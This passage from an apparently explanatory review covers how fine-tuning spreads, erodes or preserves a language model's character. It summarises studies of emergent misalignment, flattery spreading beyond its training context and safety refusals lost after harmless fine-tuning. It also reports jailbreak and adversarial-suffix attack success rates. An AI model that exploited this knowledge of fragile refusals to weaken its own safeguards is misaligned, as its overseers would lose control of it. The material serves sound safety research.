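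narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while the same habit learned under a prompt for an unusual character often appeared only under that prompt. The further the training prompt moved the model's activations from those of the default assistant, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues propose that the default assistant influences every other character the model plays, so changing the default affects them all.

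They tested this by first training a model to give its default responses under a playful prompt. When the model then learned flattery under that prompt, narrowness fell from 26 points to 6, meaning the flattery spread much further. Training on one task in the default setting also made a different habit, learned later under another prompt, spread more widely. A series of updates to a working assistant could therefore make each new habit more likely to spread, even if no single update looks dangerous.

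The amount of spread is also fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. The rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice were 98%, its rate for home repairs would be 77%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so the usual ways to reduce the spread to other topics also weakened the learning.

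Training only the last three layers produced a lower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first three (0.37 versus 0.63 from medicine to home repairs). Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Where a model stores a change can limit how far some traits spread, but a company couldn't rely on this for every trait.

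### The separation that survives

Character and factual knowledge can still vary independently in a model's behaviour. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100 after training on insecure code, with no detectable loss on a test of academic knowledge. Models can also role-play Darwin without losing their knowledge of modern physics.

The claim about distinct activations holds for light role-play but not in general. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changed when a model learned to play a historical figure. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after was about 0.97. Emergent misalignment changed the direction much more, lowering the similarity to about 0.58. These experiments don't show that character and facts are stored in separate weights.

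Training a model on facts can change its character, though for a large class of data it may not. Plausible facts about the world mostly have local effects, and training on correct advice did not make GPT-4o malicious. A weekly price list is unlikely to change an assistant's character. Text that a model can take as evidence about the assistant is riskier, especially answers in the assistant's own voice. A model that learns from use will learn largely from that kind of text, because the record of its work consists of things it has said and done.

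## What retraining erases, and whether it is really gone

Training can also erode a model's character without replacing it with another. When a model learns a repair manual, for example, the training changes weights that its manners also depend on. These changes can damage its manners whatever the text is about, even if nothing in the text suggests that the model is malicious or rude.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

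The smallest example needs only two weights, w = (w₁, w₂). The network takes an input of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and its answer is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for a situation that calls for good manners, and the polite answer is 1. The network gives that answer when its weights are (1, 0). It now has to learn a fact, that the answer to the input (0.6, 0.8) is 2. It currently answers 0.6, which is 1.4 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves the weights along the direction of the input. In total it adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.84, 1.12), which makes the weights (1.84, 1.12). The network now gives the correct answer for the fact, but its answer to the situation that calls for manners has changed from 1 to 1.84.

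If the fact's input had been (0, 1), training would have changed only the second weight, and the polite answer would have stayed at 1. The damage comes from overlap between the inputs. For inputs of length 1,

change in the old answer = error on the new fact × overlap of the two inputs

The overlap here is (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6, and 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

The network can get both answers right with weights of (1, 1.75), which give 1 for manners and 2 for the fact. Training on the fact alone doesn't reach these weights, because the loss doesn't include manners. Training on both examples together does, which is why researchers often mix old data with the new, a method called replay. Training on manners alone afterwards restores the manners answer, but it moves the weights to (1, 1.12) and lowers the answer to the fact from 2 to about 1.5. Alternating between the two examples many times eventually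 leads to (1, 1.75).

A company memo and a customer's question may share a language, a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they can overlap more in a language model than two random inputs would. In a network with billions of weights, random inputs would hardly overlap.

### A company assistant that learned and forgot

Thinking Machines measured the trade-off in October 2025, when they trained an assistant on their internal documents. They started with Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. They tested its knowledge of the documents and used IF-eval to measure how well it followed explicit instructions. Before the new training, the model scored 85% on IF-eval but only 18% on company facts, because it had never seen the documents and could only guess.

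Training on the documents alone raised the score for facts to 43% and cut the score for instructions to 45%. The model became worse at following instructions even in ordinary questions and answers, although a large network could have learned to write differently only in texts that look like company documents.

The researchers then tried replay. They didn't have Qwen's original training data, so they took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chats and instructions, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. Its own answers preserved its behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. A mixture with 30% chat kept most of the instruction following, but no mixture kept all of it, even at 100% chat. Finally, the researchers used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher in on-policy distillation, where it scored the retrained model's answers to Tulu 3 prompts.

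| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company facts | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation step used no company documents, and the teacher did not know their contents, yet the score for company facts rose by five points. The retrained model had probably already learned some facts that it failed to give when asked, and could give them once it recovered its skill at answering questions.

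Instruction following is only a proxy for character, so a model that scores 83% on IF-eval could still have become more flattering. Because the teacher graded every token, distillation may well have also restored some of the model's earlier manner, but Thinking Machines did not measure that.

Limiting the size of the update with a LoRA add-on didn't prevent the damage to instruction following, and the model learned fewer of the facts. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. On average, a model's own samples match its probabilities exactly, so the KL divergence between data and model is zero and the training should leave the model unchanged. But its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate.

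Thinking Machines suggest that the cause is chance variation. Suppose a model jokes in 10% of its answers. A batch of 20 answers should contain two jokes, but about 12% of such batches will contain none, and training on one of those makes jokes slightly rarer. The remaining data then come from a model slightly different from the one being trained, and the differences build up. *Open Character Training* also used a model's own text to strengthen its character, but that text was chosen to express particular traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits mostly persisted or faded over several cycles of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data and seldom grew stronger, but repeated preference training could amplify them.

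A model that keeps learning will go through many updates, and their effects can accumulate. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion parameters on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had only 500 examples, and a single LoRA add-on carried over from one task to the next. After each task, the researchers compared the model's next-word predictions with the original's on a fixed set of prompts, using

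KL = Σ p_new(word) × log [p_new(word) / p_original(word)]

Gemma 3 1B's divergence from the original model was 3.0 after the first task, 3.7 after the second and 8.0 after the third, while its average accuracy on the three tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.32. Qwen3.5 0.8B also diverged widely, reaching 3.3, but its accuracy ended well above where it started. A large divergence therefore means that a model has changed, but not necessarily for the worse. Much of the divergence may only reflect answer format, because the training answers were bare letters and numbers and the researchers compared only the first token of each reply. To warn of changes in character, the measurement would need longer answers and prompts that bring out character.

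### Erased, displaced or suppressed

A drop in a score does not show what happened to the behaviour behind it. Suppose an assistant used to ask before deleting files 95% of the time, but asks only 20% of the time after an update.

The habit may have been erased, meaning that the weights no longer hold what produced it. Developers would then have to teach it again from the beginning.

The model may instead have switched to a persona that doesn't ask, while remaining able to play the careful one. Emergent misalignment seems to work largely this way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a character that a model has learned but does not show. The researchers inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of an ideal assistant, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. After this pretraining, the model made better choices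 in moral dilemmas only if its post-training also used answers in that voice rather than ordinary ones.

Suppression is a third possibility. The model still plays the careful assistant and can still ask questions, but a stronger tendency, such as starting work at once, usually overrides asking. In the formula for a model that can play several characters, displacement changes p(character | situation), while erasure and suppression both change p(behaviour | character, situation).

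The clearest evidence that lost behaviour can survive in the weights comes from work on factual knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a drop in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment" rather than knowledge. The first few updates on a new task can disrupt how the model applies what it knows. Freezing the model's bottom layers reduced the problem.

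In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on biographies of fictitious people in two groups. For each type of fact, such as a home town, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered, then slowly declined. The new training never repeated any fact about group A, so the model must still have stored the recovered facts when it couldn't recall them.

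To explain this, Palit and colleagues divided the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into two parts:

change for one fact = change shared by all the old facts + change specific to that fact

The shared change pushed every answer towards the half of the list that the new people used. Subtracting it removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline. The shared change hides old facts, while the specific change gradually erases them. As the model learned the new people one by one, training mostly reversed the shared change because it had begun to interfere with that learning.

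The researchers found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text. They took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed the single direction in which it was largest. This brought back most of the old facts that the model had stopped giving, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts linked real products to their makers, recall of the old facts had not recovered by itself, but the edit still restored most of it.

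Palit and colleagues studied only facts, so extending their result to character is a conjecture. If it holds, a model that became curt after training on manuals might have shifted every reply by about the same amount, and one correction could undo the change. No single correction would work if the shift varied from one situation to another.

### Tests for what remains

Relearning is the oldest test. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and the time they save is a measure of what they had kept:

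savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps to learn at first)

If a model took 1,000 steps to learn a habit and 50 to relearn it, its savings are 95%, the reduction in training steps. But some habits are easy to teach to any model, so the test needs a control, a similar model that never had the habit. Traits that return without being retrained are even more informative. Researchers could retrain an assistant on a single habit, such as asking before it deletes files, then test whether its honesty and patience also return. If they do, the retraining has probably brought back a displaced persona. If only the retrained habit returns, either erasure or suppression could explain the result.

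A prompt can also revive lost behaviour, but this is useful evidence that the model retained the behaviour only if the prompt does not describe it. Most models will sound patient if the prompt describes a patient teacher. If a prompt gives only the persona's name and the model produces the persona's habits and opinions, those must have come from the weights. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone, since another prompt might have worked. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that some trained traits survived later training that rewarded the model for breaking its rules, but reminding the model of its constitution did not restore its refusals.

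A trait that retraining has suppressed but not erased may appear only after several attempts to elicit it, so a test with one attempt could miss it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tested models from which researchers had tried to remove a persona. It made five successive attempts at each question and used the strongest sign of the persona among them. It also held five-turn conversations in which each model's earlier replies stayed in context.

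Researchers can also intervene on the activations, or make an equivalent change to the weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, started with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. They measured the refusal direction r in the original model and used it to edit one layer of the medical one. If the layer's old output was h, its new output is

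h + α(r·h)r

The edit multiplies the activations' existing component along r, so it would do nothing if the medical model had no such component (r·h = 0). Its success is therefore better evidence that this component survived retraining than success from adding r would be, since adding r can make a model refuse harmless requests as well. Against an attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply, the edit reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. Using the refusal direction measured in the medical model itself reduced it only to 25%.

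The medical model already refused every harmful request in the plain version of the test, so the edit mainly strengthened refusals that an attacker could break. But the result suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the mechanism for refusing in place.

### Why refusals are easily lost

Refusal is the best-studied trained behaviour that disappears in later training, and it can disappear even when the later training material is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though training on harmful material reduced their safety more.

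Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace the problem to how models refuse. They gave two post-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions, but over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

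The researchers call such refusals an outlier mode. They are nearly the same whatever the request, and the model would have been unlikely to write them before safety training. To measure how unlikely, the researchers used perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 38 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely tokens.

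If a refusal is an outlier, learning it should resemble memorising an arbitrary sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a reply written for each request. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also gave them to harmful requests they had not seen in training. Training on the fixed refusal pushed on the output layer's weights about eight times as hard as training on replies written for each request, and about as hard as training on the unrelated sentence. So a refusal that returns after 100 steps of retraining may not have survived, because a model could have learned it from scratch in that time.

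The main experiment tested whether refusals persist through further training. The researchers took three models without post-training and trained each on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The answers to the harmful instructions were either stock refusals or natural ones, which explained what was wrong with the request and redirected the user. The researchers then trained the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions. Before and after this second stage, a judge model scored the models' answers to harmful requests from a standard test set.

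| Model | Type of refusal | Perplexity | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stock | 5.4 | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural | 2.5 | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Stock | 30.0 | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural | 2.8 | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock | 38.4 | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural | 3.6 | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models with natural refusals ended up safer in every case, but part of their lead was there from the start. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with natural refusals and 26 with stock ones, but the model with natural refusals kept a larger share of its safe answers (58% against 50%). The difference in the share kept was much larger in Llama, at 61% against 35%. Natural wording slowed the loss but did not prevent it, since all six versions ended up giving harmful answers more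 than half the time.

Natural refusals also survived better than stock ones when the researchers continued training Llama on mathematics problems. Its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural refusals and from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock ones.

Another comparison used preference training and varied only how the preferred reply was chosen from a pool of safe ones. At first, the model trained on randomly chosen replies gave fewer harmful answers (11.9%) than the model trained on the replies with the lowest perplexity (14.8%). After further training, it gave more (61.0% against 58.6%). The differences are small, but a developer who tested safety only before release would have picked the model that ended up less safe.

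Perplexity is only part of the explanation. Its correlation with the loss of safety was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model, but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the results. Natural refusals were also longer, more varied and more closely tied to the request, and the experiments don't separate these effects. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading assistants have.

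The models probably kept the ability to recognise harmful requests. A simple classifier that read Llama's activations could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 99.7% accuracy, even in the version without safety training. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the classifier may have picked up on topic or phrasing. Still, the model seems able to recognise harm before safety training, which then has to add the disposition to decline.

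Palit and colleagues' results suggest how so many refusals could disappear at once. If thousands of different requests lead to the same few opening words, a single shift towards complying would affect the responses to all of them. The refusals would then be suppressed, and a single correction could reverse much of the loss, which fits the success of Chhabra and colleagues' edit. But nobody has yet traced the loss of stock refusals to such a shift.

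### Warmth, candour and humour

Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 further examples about chemistry to compare how well refusals and broader values lasted. On one test, the models went from complying with about 2% of harmful requests to complying with between 20% and 60%. Scores for following the constitution and for choices in moral dilemmas also fell, but models that had seen the moral reflections from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. This early training did not clearly protect their refusals.

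Values may therefore be more durable than refusals, but the refusal test was stricter. A harmful request counted as a failure if any of five answers complied, so a model that complied in only 5% of its answers would fail on about 23% of harmful requests. For values, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, which can stay in the right order even when its open-ended answers have become worse.

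The outlier explanation fits some traits better than others. A catchphrase is much like a stock refusal, because it hardly depends on what the user wrote. Humour that responds to the conversation has to vary with it, as natural refusals do, so it should last longer. Warmth takes many forms and is common in pretraining text, so it isn't an outlier in either respect. But it appears in almost every reply, so nearly any new conversation in the training data will reinforce or weaken it, depending on how the assistant in that conversation writes.

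Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found a pattern that fits this concern about overlap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. On 30 English questions, its compassion score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the helpfulness data. After the programming data, it was 65.2%, not a significant change. When a farmer asked how to manage wild horses, the model trained on helpfulness recommended culling and gave a price per head. The model trained on programming also listed culling, but discussed the ethics and some humane alternatives.

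Seawell and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data may have suppressed compassion without destroying it, but they did not try to recover it. The data were also of uneven quality, and the model trained on them fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, so it may simply have become worse at answering. Programming data sometimes reduced compassion too. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, compassion dropped to 30.3% after training on programming and 15.4% after training on helpfulness.

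Candour may be at greater risk than warmth. An assistant shows it only when a user is wrong or a plan is bad, so ordinary training data contain few examples of it and many in which the assistant does as the user asks. Replaying general data might not help much. *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting after training on legal text, found that adding general data protected some abilities and weakened others. But in Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the new data kept compliance with harmful requests at about 2% and preserved most of the models' values. Those examples showed the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep, and the equivalent for candour would be conversations in which the assistant points out a user's mistake.

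## Weight updates that preserve character

Developers can try to prevent damage to a model's character while it learns something new, or repair the damage afterwards. Most methods come from research on preserving skills, and only a few studies have tested them on refusals or personality. Every method limits changes to something, such as the model's answers, certain weights or certain activations, so each relies on an assumption about what the model's character depends on.

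In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several methods by treating safety as the first of two tasks that a model learns in turn. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems and measured how often it gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

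| Method | What it holds steady | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Dark experience replay | Predictions on stored requests | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | Loss on stored requests | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | Last-layer activations on the new problems | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Merging (MagMax) | The largest change to each weight | 16.0% | 22.8% |
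| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Every method reduced the damage, and every one cost the model a little of its new skill.

### Replaying old behaviour

Replay mixes old examples in with the new data and doesn't require knowing which weights matter for character. But it relies on a limited set of conversations to represent that character, so traits that never appear in them get little protection.

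Dark experience replay stores the old model's scores for every possible next token along with its answers. The loss is

loss = loss on new data + λ × average of (current scores − stored scores)²

where the average runs over the stored examples and λ sets the balance between learning and preserving. The text of a refusal shows only that the model began with "I". The scores also record how close it came to beginning with "Sure", so they carry more information about the old disposition.

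Alssum and colleagues needed few stored examples to limit harmful answers. When harmful examples made up 10% of the mathematics data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers to 76.7%. Replaying 250 stored examples kept the rate to 2.3%, and replaying 50 kept it to 3.5%. But the model trained with 250 replayed examples also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Similarly, replaying only conversations where the assistant points out a mistake might produce an assistant that finds fault with sound plans. The stored examples should also include cases where it is right to agree.

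Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose the examples. They fine-tuned models on data that normally causes emergent misalignment. Mixing in random harmless conversations prevented only part of it and made more answers incoherent. The researchers then ranked the conversations by

score = (misaligned models' loss − original model's loss) ÷ original model's loss

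leaving aside a small constant that keeps the division stable. An answer with a loss of 0.5 in the original model and 2.0 in deliberately misaligned ones scores 3, which means that it is typical of the original and unlike the others. Refusals dominated the top of the ranking and made the models less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The remaining examples gave the best overall results of all the methods they tried. A developer could adapt this to character by comparing the original assistant with a version that has become curt, then replaying the conversations that best tell them apart.

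### Protecting weights and directions

Elastic weight consolidation assumes that character depends on some weights much more than on others. It adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

penalty = Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to weight i. In the two-weight network, only the first weight affects manners, so a penalty on that weight leaves the second free to change. Training then reaches (1, 1.75), the same weights that replay reaches.

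The penalty works less well if manners depend equally on both weights, as they would with an input of (0.71, 0.71). It then resists every change, including those that wouldn't affect manners, such as raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount. Language models are probably closer to this case, since facts and behaviour share weights. The method did worst at preserving safety after the mathematics training. It preserved safety better after training on code, but the model solved only 8.5% of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

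Gradient projection assumes that character depends on certain directions of change, which can involve many weights at once. If g is the update that the new data call for, and u is a direction of length 1 that would alter the old behaviour, the method uses

projected update = g − (g·u)u

In the two-weight network, training on the fact moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8), and u is (1, 0). Projection removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.8). The network's output for the fact is 1.4 too low, so the second weight has to rise by 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75, which again brings the weights to (1, 1.75). If manners depended equally on both weights, projection would block only the direction (0.71, 0.71). The weights could still move at right angles to it, though they might have to move much further to fit the fact.

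Large changes to the weights are a problem in a real network, because the directions that matter change as the weights do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, therefore recalculated these directions during training. They studied the reverse problem of making a model safer without damaging its general abilities. They used a few hundred examples to find the directions that affect helpfulness and truthfulness, then projected those directions out of each safety update. Two stages of ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%, but with projection the score was 64.0%. The protection was uneven, since the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 72.1% without projection and to 70.6% with it.

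The method protects the traits that the reference examples measure. On a hard test of short factual questions, preference training for safety lowered the same model's score from 3.33% to 1.57%. The score after training was 1.94% when the researchers protected only helpfulness and 3.17% when they protected only truthfulness. Protecting both gave 3.35% when they recalculated the directions every five steps, but only 1.50% when they calculated them once at the start. Protecting an assistant's warmth in this way may therefore not preserve its candour.

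A-GEM, the version in Alssum and colleagues' comparison, is simpler. It protects a single average direction and changes an update only when that update would increase the loss on the stored examples. It worked well on clean mathematics data, but when 10% of the data was harmful, the rate of harmful answers rose to 16.6%. Projection can do little when the new data directly contradicts the old behaviour.

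Sparse and modular methods are meant to confine new learning to weights that character doesn't depend on. Thinking Machines cite research showing that reinforcement learning changes only small subnetworks of a model, so a developer might try freezing those weights after character training. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that nothing keeps the weights for safety separate from those for capability.

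The results for such methods are mixed. MagMax compares how far each weight has moved from its starting value after each stage of training, and keeps the larger change. If safety training raises a weight by 0.3, and mathematics training then takes it to 0.4 below its starting value, the merged model keeps only the second change. Confining an update to a small LoRA add-on doesn't ensure a small change in behaviour. When Sun and colleagues used LoRA for both stages of safety training, Qwen's score for following instructions dropped to 29.4%, compared with 51.9% after unrestricted training.

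### Staying close to the old model's predictions

A KL penalty allows the weights to move anywhere as long as the model's predictions stay close to the old ones:

loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(new model ‖ old model)

This method treats character as a pattern in what the model writes, regardless of which weights produce it. It usually compares the two models only on the new training data. A penalty computed on a pump manual therefore limits changes in how the model continues manuals, but only indirectly protects how it responds to an upset customer.

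The penalty also hinders learning. Suppose the old model gave the right answer to a question about a new fact a probability of 0.001, and training raises it to 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the loss on that answer falls by about 6.8, but the KL divergence at that point is about 5.9. With λ at 1, the penalty would cancel most of the gain. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty largely prevented emergent misalignment but also made it harder for models to learn a made-up form of arithmetic. They cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after brief training without the penalty.

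Learning without forgetting is similar but compares activations. Its over-refusal rate was 3.0%, far lower than replay's. However, when harmful examples made up 20% of the mathematics data, its rate of harmful answers rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

### Which training objectives change the persona

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, made the most direct comparison of training methods' effects on personality. They used the same data and the same size of LoRA add-on for six objectives:

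- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- direct preference optimization
- conditional fine-tuning, which marks examples with a control token such as "safe"
- inoculation prompting, which openly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model links it to the request
- odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning with a term favouring safe answers over unsafe ones
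- fine-tuning with a KL penalty

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers repeated parts of the study with Gemma 2 and Qwen models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The training data covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. The researchers measured persona drift with questions about the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score was the average probability that the model gave the answer typical of someone with the trait.

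With small and medium amounts of training, most changes in this score were within the margin of error for every objective. Clear differences appeared only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, where supervised fine-tuning on correct mathematics solutions raised the score most. Direct preference optimization and inoculation prompting raised it less. With ORPO and the KL penalty, the score was statistically indistinguishable from the original model's at every amount of training.

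The KL result is easier to interpret than the ORPO result. ORPO's training included pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which may have helped keep the persona stable. These pairs can't be the whole explanation, because direct preference optimization also used them and the persona still drifted. The ORPO model also learned less mathematics. After training on 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the test problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

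Models with stable Dark Triad scores weren't always safer in other ways. On the mathematics dataset, jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests) succeeded most often against the KL-trained models, at an average rate of 11.5%, compared with 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, the margins of error for all six objectives overlapped. The Dark Triad test also relies on a model's answers about itself, which are a poor guide to its behaviour. The study is good evidence that the choice of objective affects how a model describes its values after long training, but weaker evidence about whether the model acts on them.

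### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation, which restored most of the company assistant's instruction following, works as follows:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the new training, which serves as the teacher.
2. The retrained model, the student, writes answers to a set of prompts. By default, Thinking Machines use 64 prompts at a time and four answers to each.
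3. The teacher processes each answer and calculates the probability it would have given to every token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. Each token earns a reward, log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token).
5. An update makes tokens with high rewards more likely, and the student writes new answers.

Maximising the average reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student(token) × log [p_student(token) / p_teacher(token)]

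Suppose the next word can make a reply either polite or curt. The student gives each option a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the polite word 0.9 and the curt word 0.1. The polite word then scores log(0.9/0.5) ≈ +0.59, and the curt word scores log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. The divergence is (0.5 × −0.59) + (0.5 × 1.61), or about 0.51 nats. It reaches zero when the student also gives the polite word a probability of 0.9.

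The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over what the student writes, whereas ordinary imitation averages over what the teacher writes. The ordinary divergence in this example is 0.37 nats. If the teacher were curt only 1% of the time, the reverse divergence would roughly triple to 1.61 nats, while the ordinary one would rise only to 0.64. Reverse KL is therefore especially sensitive to behaviour that the teacher would almost never show.

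The scores also show where an answer goes wrong. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores were lowest at the words that began the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from that reasoning. Similarly, the opening words of a curt reply would probably receive most of the correction.

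On-policy distillation can restore a lost behaviour only if the student still shows it occasionally. If the chance of a polite reply had fallen to 1 in 10,000, only about 2.5% of batches of 256 answers would contain one to reward. The method therefore works better for habits that training has suppressed than for those it has erased, which may first need ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

The prompts determine what the teacher can correct. A recipe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) pairs ordinary prompts with versions that put the model under pressure to misbehave. For candour, the second version might add that the user is proud of a flawed plan. The recipe also includes unchanged "anchor" prompts to keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to the frozen teacher's.

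### Learning facts in the model's own voice

An older model used as the teacher can't supply new facts, because it wasn't trained on them. Self-distillation can avoid this problem. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as distillation in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with different input.

Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, uses different input. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher a question together with an example of a good answer, and gave the student only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's:

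loss = KL(p(answer | question) ‖ p(answer | question, example))

If the example is a curt passage from the pump manual, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce the passage, including its tone. The teacher can use the passage and still reply in the model's usual manner, so the student may learn the repair without the tone.

The researchers tested whether the teacher stays close to the original model. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of problems without examples and all of them with examples. The teacher's predictions were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples.

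They then taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, using Wikipedia articles it had not seen in pretraining. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
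| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

In another test, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning its earlier skills declined. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning followed by distillation from the old model, as Thinking Machines had done. This restored only part of the general ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

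None of these tests measured personality, but one came close by measuring whether a model kept its habit of reasoning at length before answering. Olmo 3 7B Think normally averages 4,612 tokens per response. Fine-tuning on medical answers that contained no reasoning cut this to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT on the same answers, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

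SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from examples in its context window, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion parameters. Student models also sometimes picked up the teacher's verbal habits by accident, beginning answers with "Based on the text…" although they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly solved this. Because SDFT preserves a model's manner so well, it may be poorly suited to teaching a new one, and it struggled to turn a model that answered directly into one that reasoned at length.

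### When self-distillation fails

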